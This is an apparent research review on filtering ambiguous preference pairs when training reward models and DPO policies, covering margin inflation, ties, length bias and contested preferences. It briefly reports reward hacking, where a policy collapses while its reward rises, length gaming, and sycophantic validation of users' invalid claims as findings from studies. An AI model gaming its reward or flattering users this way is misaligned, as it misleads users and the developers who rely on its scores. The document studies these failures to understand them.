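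A developer can also get clearer AI labels by choosing which answers to compare. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) trained a judge on half of the available human labels, sampled 64 answers to each new prompt, and paired the answer the judge ranked best with the one it ranked worst. They prove that if the judge's probabilities are all within 0.05 of the true ones, at least 90% of these labels are right as the number of samples grows. Adding the pairs raised reward-model accuracy by up to 2.3%, compared with about 1% from doubling the human data. The answers came from the policy's own starting model, so the gain may come as much from the answers' relevance as from the pairs' wide margins.

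### Clear pairs and close ones

Filtering can make a reward model more accurate overall but less accurate on close pairs, where accuracy matters most. Suppose a test set has 80 clear pairs and 20 close ones. A reward model trained without filtering gets 90% of the clear pairs and 65% of the close ones right, or 85% overall. A second model, trained on filtered labels, gets 96% and 55%, or about 88% overall. If the developer also filtered the test set, it would lose the close pairs, and the results would show only the improvement on clear pairs.

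The second reward model is better for training a weak policy, which still writes many bad answers. A strong policy's answers to the same prompt are mostly close in quality. On pairs of such answers, the second model is only 5 points more accurate than guessing, while the first is 15 points more accurate.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give a mathematical reason to care about the best answers. Under the usual penalty, reinforcement learning multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its score, so high-scoring answers gain exponentially more weight. They put quality on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.9 means better than 90% of the starting policy's answers. If the reward model only rearranges the scores, the trained policy's average quality is

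$$\int_0^1 q(s)\,w(s)\,ds, \qquad w(s) = \frac{e^{s/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt}$$

where $q(s)$ is the true quality of an answer with score $s$, and $w(s)$ is the weight that training gives to that score. With $\beta = 0.1$, a perfect reward model gives an average quality of 0.90. If a reward model ranks the bottom half of the answers in reverse order, the average is still 0.90. If it ranks the top half in reverse, the average falls to 0.60. Yet both faulty models order exactly 75% of random pairs correctly. A single accuracy figure can't tell them apart.

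The same study tested this idea with AI-written grading rubrics instead of preference labels. GPT-4.1 refined each rubric by comparing two answers from either a good model or a great one. Policies trained with rubrics from the great pairs had win rates 0.3 to 4.1 points higher across four sets of prompts. GPT-4.1 also judged the policies, but scores on a separate health benchmark improved too. The experiment varied the quality of the answers, not the margin between them, so it supports the theory but doesn't show that filtering by margin is harmful.

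Newer benchmarks use harder pairs. According to *RightDiff* (2026), RM-Bench checks for two failures that RewardBench rarely exposes: missing a subtle error and being swayed by a polished style. The two benchmarks can rank reward models differently. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that an older Skywork model with 8 billion parameters beat OffsetBias on RewardBench, 93.1 to 89.0, but lost to it on RM-Bench, 64.7 to 71.3. Across 31 open reward models, moving from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench brought no consistent gain on other tests. Style differences also remain difficult. In *RMGAP* (2026), which controls for correctness and varies only style, the best of 24 reward models ordered 70% of pairs correctly.

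Reward models trained on filtered data can still do well on hard pairs. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* models were trained on 26 million pairs with a mixture of human and AI labels, selected from 40 million partly by agreement with existing reward models. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 85.2 on RewardBench, almost 10 points below a competitor with 27 billion. On the other six benchmarks it averaged 68.6, against the competitor's 67.0. The process also included human checking and extra labels for pairs like those the reward model got wrong, so these results can't be attributed to filtering alone.

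### From reward model to policy

Reward-model accuracy predicts policy quality best when the policy starts out weak, because a weak policy can improve a lot by learning obvious distinctions. He and colleagues used two versions of their Gemma reward model to label the same pairs, then trained a basic Gemma-2B policy on each set of labels. The self-trained version was 10 points more accurate on average but no better on Chat-Hard. The policy trained on its labels scored 2.29 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 1.76 for the other policy and 1.41 before training.

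With stronger judges and policies, similar judge accuracy can lead to very different training results. *R-Align* (2026) compared two AI judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had comparable scores on standard benchmarks. The reward rose steadily under both during reinforcement learning. On outside tests, however, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The collapse is an example of reward hacking, where a policy learns to raise its reward without writing better answers.

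*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also reports that RewardBench is generally a useful guide, but that a higher score does not always mean a better policy. Policies trained with its 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise their scores by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length was much more stable, and accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 3% higher. A filter that keeps mostly pairs in which the longer answer wins could also make a reward model favor long answers, without lowering its accuracy on a test set that has the same bias.

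*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that a reward model's accuracy was a good guide to its performance when it was used to pick the best of several answers. In reinforcement learning, high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient for good results, which also depended on the training setup. Picking the best answer leaves the policy unchanged, so the reward model keeps scoring the same kind of answer. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards whatever scores well, including answers unlike any in the filtered training pairs.

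## Does removing ambiguous pairs bias what the model learns?

Removing ambiguous pairs can bias the model, depending on how the developer chooses them. If the filter uses the same noisy score that produced the labels, the remaining data makes preferences look stronger than they are. Filtering can also change the mix of lengths, topics and opinions in a dataset, but hardly anyone has measured this change. Many of these biases start with the judge and would reach the model even without a filter.

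### Selecting on the content of a pair

Some selection rules ignore which answer won. A developer might keep only pairs about cooking, for example, or only pairs whose answers differ in length by at least 50 words. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show why such a rule can be harmless. They write the Bradley–Terry loss as

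$$L = C + Z\,\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega \,\big\|\, \sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big]$$

$\omega$ is the probability, in the data, that answer $y$ beats answer $y'$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probability is from it. The average is over the pairs in the dataset, and training can't change $C$ or $Z$. Selecting pairs by content changes how often each kind of pair enters the average, but it doesn't change $\omega$. So if some reward function matches $\omega$ on every pair, it still minimises the loss after selection.

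In practice, a reward model may be unable to match every preference. Suppose people prefer longer answers by a margin of 1 when they ask for an explanation, and shorter answers by the same margin when they ask a quick question. A reward model that can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart will learn no length preference from equal numbers of each. If a filter keeps all the explanation pairs but only a third of the quick-question pairs, the same model will learn a preference of 0.47 for longer answers, even though the quality of the labels hasn't changed.

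Pukdee and colleagues simulated preferences that no set of Bradley–Terry scores could reproduce. After 131,072 comparisons, the model's win probabilities were still wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 when the scores could reproduce the preferences. More data doesn't remove this kind of error, and the pairs that remain after filtering determine which predictions it affects.

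Filtering can also leave too few comparisons like those the model will face later. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback. The model trained on SHP, a set of Reddit answers, had the smallest average margin (8.8) but reached 78.4% accuracy. The one trained on HH-RLHF had an average margin of 10.8 and reached 74.0%. SHP scored better on a measure of how well the training comparisons cover the differences in the test set, and HH-RLHF's wider margin did not make up for its poorer coverage.

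### Selecting on the judge's own score

A margin filter that uses the labelling judge's score is different, because the score also decided who won. By Bayes' rule, the margin that Bradley–Terry training recovers from the filtered data is

$$m_{\text{fit}} = m + \log\frac{P(\text{keep} \mid y_1 \text{ wins})}{P(\text{keep} \mid y_2 \text{ wins})}$$

where $m$ is the true margin in favour of $y_1$. The extra term is zero if the filter keeps wins and losses equally often.

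If the first answer in a pair is better by a true margin of 1, the judge's score is $s = 1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise from the standard logistic distribution. The judge picks the first answer when $s$ is positive, which happens 73.1% of the time. Over a large number of such pairs, the fitted margin is $\log(0.731/0.269) = 1$, the same as the true margin. The noise doesn't bias the fitted margin because the Bradley–Terry model assumes noise of this form.

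Now keep only the pairs where $s$ is above 1 or below −1. A correct label survives if $\varepsilon$ is above 0, which happens 50% of the time. A wrong label survives if $\varepsilon$ is below −2, which happens 11.9% of the time. The filter keeps 62% of the pairs, and 81% of those have the right label. The fitted margin is $\log(0.5/0.119)$, or 1.43. If the filter requires a score above 2 in size, it keeps 32% of the pairs and the fitted margin rises to 1.74. For any threshold $t$,

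$$m_{\text{fit}} = \log\frac{1+e^{t+m}}{1+e^{t-m}}$$

which approaches $2m$ as $t$ grows, so even the strictest filter can't do more than double the margin.

The filtered labels are more accurate, and the model still learns that the first answer is better. But it learns that the first answer would win 81% of the time, when the true figure is 73%. The overestimate matters if the developer uses the probabilities, for example as confidence weights, or if the size of the margin controls how far a policy moves.

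Filtering with a second judge avoids the problem if its errors are unrelated to the first judge's and the filter ignores which answer the second judge prefers. Huang and colleagues meet the second condition by filtering on the absolute margin. Deng and colleagues instead keep pairs in which the reward model prefers the *chosen* answer by a wide margin. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A and the reward model strongly prefers A too. This filter keeps every label for A and drops every label for B, so the 70% preference becomes 100%. It also removes mistaken labels, which is probably why it can still improve a policy.

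### Do shrinkage and inflation cancel out?

Random errors in the labels have the opposite effect. Reversing 10% of the unfiltered labels in the example at random lowers the better answer's win rate to 68.5% and the fitted margin from 1 to 0.78. Deng and colleagues argue for filtering on the grounds that such errors shrink a model's parameters towards zero and that selecting large margins inflates them, which can offset the shrinkage.

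In their model, a label is right with probability $\sigma(m+\zeta)$, where $\zeta$ is an error beyond the randomness that Bradley–Terry already allows for. When $m+\zeta$ is positive, the chance of a reversed label is a convex function of $\zeta$, so an error in the wrong direction raises it by more than an equal error in the right direction lowers it. These errors therefore increase reversals on average and shrink the fitted margin. If the true margin is 1 and $\zeta$ is equally likely to be 2 or −2, the average of $\sigma(3)$ and $\sigma(-1)$ is 0.61, which gives a fitted margin of 0.45 instead of 1. The inflation occurs because selecting pairs with a large $m+\zeta$ favours those where $\zeta$ happened to be positive.

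Their proof assumes that the error is small compared with the margin. This assumption doesn't matter much, because symmetric errors of any size shrink the margin, as in the example with errors of 2 and a margin of 1.

A more important assumption is that the judge's errors are unrelated to the content of the answers. Suppose a judge always adds 2 to the margin in favour of the longer answer. A reward model that can detect length will learn the right weight for quality and a separate bonus of 2 for length. Because the error has not shrunk the quality weight, filtering inflates both that weight and the length bonus beyond their original values.

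The inflation argument also assumes that the filter selects on the score that produced the label. Their experiments on fixed datasets show that the filter works, but they don't test this explanation because the labels and margins came from different sources.

Even where all the assumptions hold, the error rate determines the shrinkage and the threshold determines the inflation. The table applies the formula above to three true margins. In the last two columns, 10% of the labels are reversed at random after the judge scores the pairs.

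| True margin | Fitted, all pairs | Scores above 1 in size | Scores above 2 in size | All pairs, 10% reversed | Scores above 1, 10% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.74 | 0.78 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.89 | 4.69 | 1.83 | 2.03 |

With 10% of labels reversed, a threshold of 1 slightly overcorrects the two smaller margins and leaves the largest a third too small. No threshold can fix the largest, because the better answer can win at most 90% of the time, which limits the fitted margin to $\log 9$, or about 2.2. A threshold of about 0.7 happens to recover a true margin of 1, but a developer would have to know the error rate to find that threshold.

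### Labels from a deterministic reward model

A reward model gives the same pair the same scores every time, so repeating the comparison never changes the winner. Each pair's win probability is therefore 0 or 1. Only regularisation or early stopping then limits the fitted margins, with or without a filter, so the filter's threshold matters less.

The judge still makes errors, but its error on each pair is now fixed. Across many pairs with a true margin of 1, these errors can act as the random noise $\varepsilon$. If the student can't predict from the text which pairs the judge got wrong, the errors are effectively random and the figures in the table still apply. But if it can predict them, for example because the judge favours long answers, it learns to make the same errors.

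The way a developer builds the pairs also affects the margins. Pukdee and colleagues show that when the developer draws chosen and rejected answers independently, the fitted score of an answer is $\log(p_+/p_-)$, the log of how many times more likely it is to appear as a chosen answer than as a rejected one. Suppose the chosen answer is the best of $N$ samples and the rejected one is a single random sample. The fitted margin between an answer that beats 90% of samples and one that beats 50% is then $(N-1)\log(0.9/0.5)$. For the same two answers, that margin is 2.4 with 5 samples and 5.3 with 10.

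*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) proves that the margin grows linearly with $N$, the number of answers sampled, for two ways of building pairs, and that it grows faster when more of the model's answers fall between the two being compared. So a student trained on such pairs can become more certain because its developer sampled more answers, even if people's preferences are no stronger.

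### How far the policy moves

Larger margins also move a DPO policy further from its reference model. According to Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, the ideal DPO policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

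where $\gamma$ is the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$. The log of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is the fitted margin, so training shifts the gap between the two log-probabilities by the fitted margin divided by $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a margin of 1 shifts the gap by 10, and a margin inflated to 1.43 shifts it by 14.3. For this pair, filtering at a threshold of 1 is equivalent to keeping all the data and lowering $\beta$ to 0.07.

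These are the values at the end of ideal training, and real runs usually stop earlier. But they suggest that a weaker pull towards the starting policy, the alternative explanation for Lin and colleagues' results, could apply to DPO too. A developer could test this explanation by training on all the pairs with several smaller values of $\beta$.

A true tie has a $\gamma$ of 0.5, which makes the last factor 1, so the ideal policy keeps the reference model's ratio. Ties in the training data therefore help keep the policy close to the reference model, and filtering them out removes this effect.

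### Ties the model never saw

Chen and colleagues tested this on machine translation. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of how close a translation is to a human one. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations of a sentence formed a clear pair, and the two with the most similar scores formed a tied pair. For Chinese to English, this gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. The same BLEURT scores determined both the labels and which pairs were close, much as an AI judge's scores do when they are used to filter its own labels.

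They trained some models only on the clear pairs and others on both kinds, then measured the implicit margins on new pairs. They also tried two losses that allow for ties. The Rao–Kupper loss, named after two statisticians who proposed the underlying model in 1967, uses

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma(d-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(d-\alpha)\,\sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

where $d$ is the implicit margin and $\alpha$ is how large a difference has to be before a judge notices it. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to $\log 3$, so two equal answers tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. At a margin of 3, the win probability is 0.87 and the tie probability 0.11. The Davidson loss gives the same probabilities for equal answers but makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. On a pair labelled as a tie, both losses push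 the margin towards zero, while ordinary DPO always pushes it towards the nominal winner.

The table gives the average margins with $\beta$ at 0.1, and their standard deviations in brackets.

| Training | New clear pairs | New tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 (12.0) | 0.7 (13.2) |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 (3.3) | 0.4 (4.8) |
| Rao–Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 (4.3) | 0.0 (1.3) |
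| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 (5.8) | 0.0 (2.0) |

All four models had an average margin near zero on tied pairs, but the spread of their margins differed greatly. The model trained only on clear pairs gave most ties a preference probability close to 0 or 1, with about as many near 0 as near 1, even though the translations were of equal quality. If its margins follow a normal distribution, it gave one translation a probability above 95% in about four in five ties. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO moved the probabilities closer to 0.5, and the tie-aware losses moved the margins even closer to zero.

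Overconfidence did not make the translations worse. With ordinary DPO, the best models for translation and for summarising Reddit posts were all trained without ties. Models trained with tie-aware losses performed as well while staying closer to the reference model in KL divergence. That fits the idea that ties keep a model close to the reference, and it also means that a developer who cares only about output quality has little reason to worry about removing them.

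False confidence is a bigger problem if someone later uses the policy's implicit margins to label or select data, as several methods in earlier sections do. When the margins were used as a three-way classifier under the Rao–Kupper rule, the model trained only on clear pairs identified 87% of new clear pairs but only 33% of ties. The model trained with the Rao–Kupper loss identified 75% of clear pairs and 72% of ties.

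This contrast is more extreme than an ordinary filter would produce, because the clear pairs were the best and worst of 32 translations. Also, two translations with the same BLEURT score may not look equal to a reader.

### Working out close preferences from strong ones

A model that never sees a close pair has to infer the preference between its two responses from stronger preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the margin between A and B is the margin between A and C plus the margin between C and B. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that the inferred preference can be very sensitive to small changes in the other two when their probabilities are near 0 or 1.

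In the paper's example, A beats C with probability 0.99 and C beats B with probability 0.02, which implies that A beats B 67% of the time. Two models learn the same value for the second preference, but their values for the first, 0.9999 and 0.9801, differ by two percentage points. The first model then gives A a 99.5% chance of beating B, and the second gives it 50%, a difference of almost 50 points. (The paper reports 96% for the first model, but its formula gives 99.5%.)

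The training loss does little to prevent this. If A wins every comparison with C, the loss on that pair is 0.02 for one model and 0.0001 for the other. Both are close to zero, so more training on that pair would barely change either model. Direct comparisons of A and B would show which model is right, but a margin filter removes them.

In simulations, Pukdee and colleagues found that models ordered answers more accurately when the true margins were larger, and improved most on the closest pairs. But they enlarged the margins by spreading out the true scores. A filter leaves those scores unchanged and removes the evidence about how close answers compare.

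### Does filtering favour longer answers?

If a judge likes long answers, its margins tend to be widest when the longer answer is better. Suppose the longer answer is better in half of all pairs, the quality differences follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge adds 0.5 to the longer answer's score. The longer answer then wins 69% of all comparisons, 82% of those with a margin above 1, and 91% of those with a margin above 2.

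*A Long Way to Go* (2023) found a similar pattern in real reward models. It trained them on three datasets and tracked each training pair's margin. The label favoured the longer answer in 56 to 63% of pairs overall, and this share rose steadily with the margin. In most pairs with strongly negative margins, the label favoured the shorter answer while the reward model confidently favoured the longer one. If such a model had labelled those pairs itself, it would have chosen the longer answer by a wide margin, and a filter would have kept them.

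The same work also trained on roughly the half of the data with low-confidence margins. The correlation between reward and length fell in all three datasets, from 0.72 to 0.67, 0.55 to 0.31 and 0.67 to 0.57. Accuracy also fell, by 3 to 11 points. Close pairs seem to contain less of the length signal, but they are also harder to learn from.

Language models that compare answers directly can also prefer longer ones. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to three creative-writing prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. When the difference in length was large, GPT-4 almost always preferred the longer answer. On HH-RLHF, it agreed with people much more often when they had chosen the longer answer than when they had chosen the shorter one. GPT-4 is now an old model, and some judges prefer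 shorter text, as the judge of Chinese essays in an earlier section did.

There are a few direct measurements of how filtering affects answer length, and they disagree. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, the average length fell as the required gap between ratings rose, perhaps partly because GPT-4o's usually shorter answers made up more of the chosen ones. Deng and colleagues report the length of their policies' answers after each of three rounds of training.

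| Policy | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, all pairs | 1,496 | 1,897 | 2,736 |
| Base model, filtered | 1,624 | 1,901 | 2,565 |
| Instruct model, all pairs | 2,173 | 2,366 | 2,860 |
| Instruct model, filtered | 2,091 | 2,316 | 2,774 |

By the third round, the filtered policies wrote slightly shorter answers than the unfiltered ones. Both had become much more long-winded, so repeated training on the judge's preferences affected length far more than the filter did. But Gao and colleagues found that selecting easy pairs tended to produce longer answers. Whether filtering lengthens or shortens answers probably depends on the judge and on which answers the developer started with.

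A simple control can test whether a filter is selecting for length. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* compared its selected tenth of a dataset with the longest tenth. A reward model trained on the longest pairs scored 73.0% on RewardBench, better than one trained on random pairs but clearly worse than one trained on the selected pairs. The method therefore doesn't just pick long answers, though it selects pairs with small margins, where a length bias should be weakest.

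*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) corrects for length bias before using reward models to select pairs. It balances their training data by length and adds a loss term that discourages higher scores for long answers. Nobody appears to have made comparable measurements of other aspects of style, such as headings, bullet points or tone, before and after a margin filter.

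### Which topics disappear?

The closest thing to a before-and-after count of topics comes from Djuhera and colleagues, who combined five public datasets into a smaller one. They kept pairs with a well-written prompt, a chosen answer that their reward model scored above the rejected one, and a high enough score for the chosen answer. They report these shares for TuluDPO, the largest of the five, and for the first version of the filtered mixture:

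| Topic | TuluDPO | Filtered mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 48.6% | 28.5% |
| Reasoning | 19.0% | 5.8% |
| Coding | 12.7% | 17.3% |
| Mathematics | 5.3% | 24.8% |

The true shift may be smaller, because elsewhere the same paper lists TuluDPO as 38% information seeking and 17% mathematics, which would make the changes about 10 and 8 points. The comparison also mixes the effect of filtering with that of merging datasets, and the filter did not require a large margin.

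The shift seems to have made the policies slightly worse at following precise instructions. Those trained on the filtered mixture did about a point worse than those trained on TuluDPO. Djuhera and colleagues then added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs and 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs, some with lower-quality prompts. The new policies beat the ones trained on TuluDPO by 0.8 points for Llama and 1.8 for Qwen. So some of the pairs that the quality filter removed may have been useful, although the extra data could have helped for other reasons.

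Indirect evidence about margins comes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where users compare two anonymous answers and can declare a draw. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) had GPT-4.1 rate the questions in 3,000 of these comparisons for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The most subjective questions were more likely to produce a winner. Dropping draws would therefore remove more of the easy, objective questions and leave a larger share of subjective ones.

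Dropping draws would modestly reduce the share of the easiest questions, which runs against the shift towards easier prompts suggested earlier. If 30% of other questions end in a draw, 41% of the easiest ones do, so dropping draws would keep 70% of the other questions and 59% of the easiest. The easiest questions probably draw more often because most language models can now answer them correctly.

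An AI judge might drop quite different questions than people would, since it doesn't call ties where they do. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn questions from the same site. It picked the answer that the user rejected 1,102 times, compared with 817 times for a method that checks the facts in each answer. A judge that rarely calls a tie would leave more of the easy questions in the data, with a somewhat arbitrary winner.

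Filtering by consistency can change the mix too, as it did with the languages in Devine's experiment.

### Contested questions and minority views

A small margin can mean that people don't care much which answer wins, or that they care a lot but disagree. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A by a margin of 2, and the other 30% prefer B by the same margin. Overall, A wins 65% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 0.63. A judge that has learned the average preference would give this pair the same margin as a pair where everyone prefers A by 0.63, and a threshold of 1 would remove both pairs.

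*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair. Annotators disagreed about the winner in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where they had only slight preferences. In samples of these disagreements, the level of detail played a part in 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while factual or other errors played a part in 14% and 24%. Other causes were vague requests and different views on when a model should refuse. Most of the disagreement therefore reflected what people wanted, and a filter that treats it all as noise would remove information about their preferences.

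However, real reward models don't always give contested pairs small margins. Zhang and colleagues trained one on the annotators' combined five-point ratings from HelpSteer2. Its average margin was 1.57 where people agreed on a winner, 0.86 where most called a tie, and 1.22 where they disagreed. Where people on both sides had strong preferences, it was 1.34. A margin filter would probably keep many of these contested pairs, labeled with only one side's preference.

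A filter based on agreement between judges has the opposite effect, removing contested questions instead of keeping them with one answer marked as right. For example, the original release of HelpSteer2 contained about 10,000 of the full set's 12,000 pairs because its creators had excluded those with high disagreement.

The type of claim also matters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, Meta, 2026) measured how often the preferred answer validated the user's claim more than the other answer did. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more validating minus the share in which it was less validating.

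| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In Chatbot Arena, people preferred validation most strongly when the user's moral claim was invalid. The more of those pairs a filter kept, the more flattering the trained model would be. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking each type of claim separately and reweighting the data before training, but they did not test a filter.

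Margin filtering could plausibly remove minority views, but no published study seems to have counted viewpoints before and after filtering. Such a count would need several human labels for each pair and some information about who gave them, and most preference datasets have neither.

### Would the bias be there anyway?

Many of these problems can occur without a filter. In the example of a judge that adds 0.5 for length, the longer answer won 69% of the comparisons before any filtering. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback can turn a slight length preference in the data into a large one in the policy. The Meta study trained a small Llama model against an AI judge's scores, so it had no preference pairs to filter. The model wrongly agreed with users about 3 percentage points more often when the judge's instructions emphasised values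 such as supportiveness and empathy than when they played those values down.

The mathematics partly supports this reply. In the worked example, the fitted margin always rises with the true margin, so filtering by the judge's score exaggerates preferences without reordering them. If 100 extra words raise the judge's score as much as one fewer factual mistake, the filtered labels imply the same trade-off. A flexible student model with plenty of data would learn the same preferences from filtered or unfiltered labels, but more strongly from the filtered ones.

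Students usually have limited data, and the filter removes the pairs where length and quality favor different responses by nearly equal amounts. Those pairs are the best evidence of how much the judge values length and quality. Without them, a student that rewards length alone can fit most of the labels. How often this happens in practice is unknown.

Removing the bias directly also has drawbacks. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that balancing the data by length reduces the correlation between reward and length, but lowers accuracy and more than doubles the failure rate on prompts where people want a longer answer.

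On contested questions, dropping a pair may even do less harm than keeping it. A well-calibrated judge that gives hard labels always picks the majority's answer, so keeping the pair trains the policy to treat the majority's view as the only one. Dropping the pair also leaves the minority's view out of the labels, but it doesn't train the policy against that view, so the policy stays closer to where it started on that question.

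## What can be done with ambiguous pairs other than dropping them?

Instead of dropping an ambiguous pair, a developer can train the model to imitate the chosen answer, train it on the probability that one answer is better rather than on a verdict, or get a better label. Each method has improved results in some experiments. But only one of those experiments compared its method with dropping the same pairs, and its ratings came from GPT-4, not from a weak judge.

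### Imitate the chosen answer

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, first measured how badly close pairs suit DPO. They split UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the two answers' ratings and trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 random pairs from each group. The smaller the gap, the worse the policy. They suggest that the small differences between similar answers produce unstable gradients, and that DPO can then make both answers less likely. (Large-margin pairs can do this too, as they did to Deng and colleagues' Mistral model.)

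Their method, MixDPO, sorts the pairs from the largest gap to the smallest and runs ordinary DPO on those with a gap of at least 0.5. It then switches to supervised training on the chosen answers of the remaining 7,387 pairs, about 12% of the dataset. The loss for one of these pairs is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,\,y_{w,<t})$$

where $y_{w,t}$ is token number $t$ of the chosen answer, $y_{w,<t}$ is everything before it, and $T$ is the answer's length. The rejected answer does not appear.

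The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The third row is Gao and colleagues' filter, which drops the pairs with the highest DPO loss.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 3.7 | 10.2 | 3.9 | 4.82 |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 | 5.94 |
| Drop hard pairs | 8.9 | 30.4 | 20.5 | 5.82 |
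| MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 | 6.17 |

MixDPO did best on two benchmarks but worse than ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard. Its raw win rate rose by 20 points and its length-controlled win rate by 5, so longer answers probably account for part of the gain. With Mistral-7B, MixDPO beat ordinary DPO by 2.5 points on length-controlled win rate and matched it on Arena-Hard.

The third row doesn't isolate the effect of dropping close pairs, because Gao and colleagues' filter measures difficulty differently and removes a different set of pairs. Pang and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison, in which every run began with the same DPO training on the clear pairs. Training then stopped in one run, continued with DPO on the close pairs in another, and in a third switched to imitating the chosen answers from the close pairs. They report that imitation gave a notably better length-controlled win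 rate than stopping, with little or no loss in raw win rate.

Supervised training on the chosen answer in a close pair can teach the policy what a reasonable answer to that prompt looks like, but not why one answer is better than the other. Wrong labels therefore do less harm than they do in DPO. For example, GPT-4 split five to five over the two replies about wearing a life jacket. If the label is backwards, DPO pushes the policy away from the slightly better reply, while supervised training just teaches it the slightly worse one. But supervised training depends on the chosen answer being good in its own right. In the HH-RLHF pair where both answers to a question about Iraq are "You're welcome.", the policy learns nothing from DPO because identical answers cancel, whereas supervised training would teach it to give that answer.

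Imitation helped less as Pang and colleagues moved more pairs to supervised training. Raising the threshold to 1 moved 18,653 pairs and lowered the length-controlled win rate to 6.5. With 30,653 pairs it was 3.8, no better than before DPO. Dropping those pairs would probably have done less harm, since other experiments trained good policies on a tenth of the same dataset. Imitating every chosen answer in UltraFeedback, without any DPO, cut Llama's raw win rate from 10.2 to 1.7. The chosen answers are evidently poor examples to copy, so it is somewhat surprising that copying 7,387 of them helped.

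MixDPO also depends on identifying the right pairs. In one test, Pang and colleagues swapped the closest tenth of the data with the next closest tenth, so DPO trained on the near ties and imitation used slightly clearer pairs. The length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4 to 8.7, below ordinary DPO. Sorting by a reward model's score margin instead of the ratings gave 7.1, although that run used a tenth of the learning rate. With a stronger starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, score margins and ratings worked about equally well (29.0 and 29.5). A weak judge would misplace more pairs than this swap did, and nobody has tried the method with one.

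Supervised training on the chosen answer in a pair requires no new ratings, and it takes less compute than DPO because it doesn't use the rejected answer or a reference model.

### Train on a probability

A soft label keeps the judge's doubt. If the judge gives the chosen answer a probability $p$, the simplest way to use it in DPO is to mix the losses for the two possible labels:

$$L = -p\log\sigma(h) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-h)$$

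where $h$ is the implicit margin. This loss is smallest when $\sigma(h) = p$. For a pair at 0.6, the policy should therefore stop at an implicit margin of 0.41, whereas ordinary DPO never stops.

Soft labels have been used since the start of large-scale training on AI preferences. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic had a language model choose the less harmful of two answers, labelled A and B, in 182,831 comparisons. Anthropic then used the probabilities the model gave the two letters as targets for a reward model. Soft labels worked much better than hard ones, which the researchers attributed to the probabilities being fairly well calibrated.

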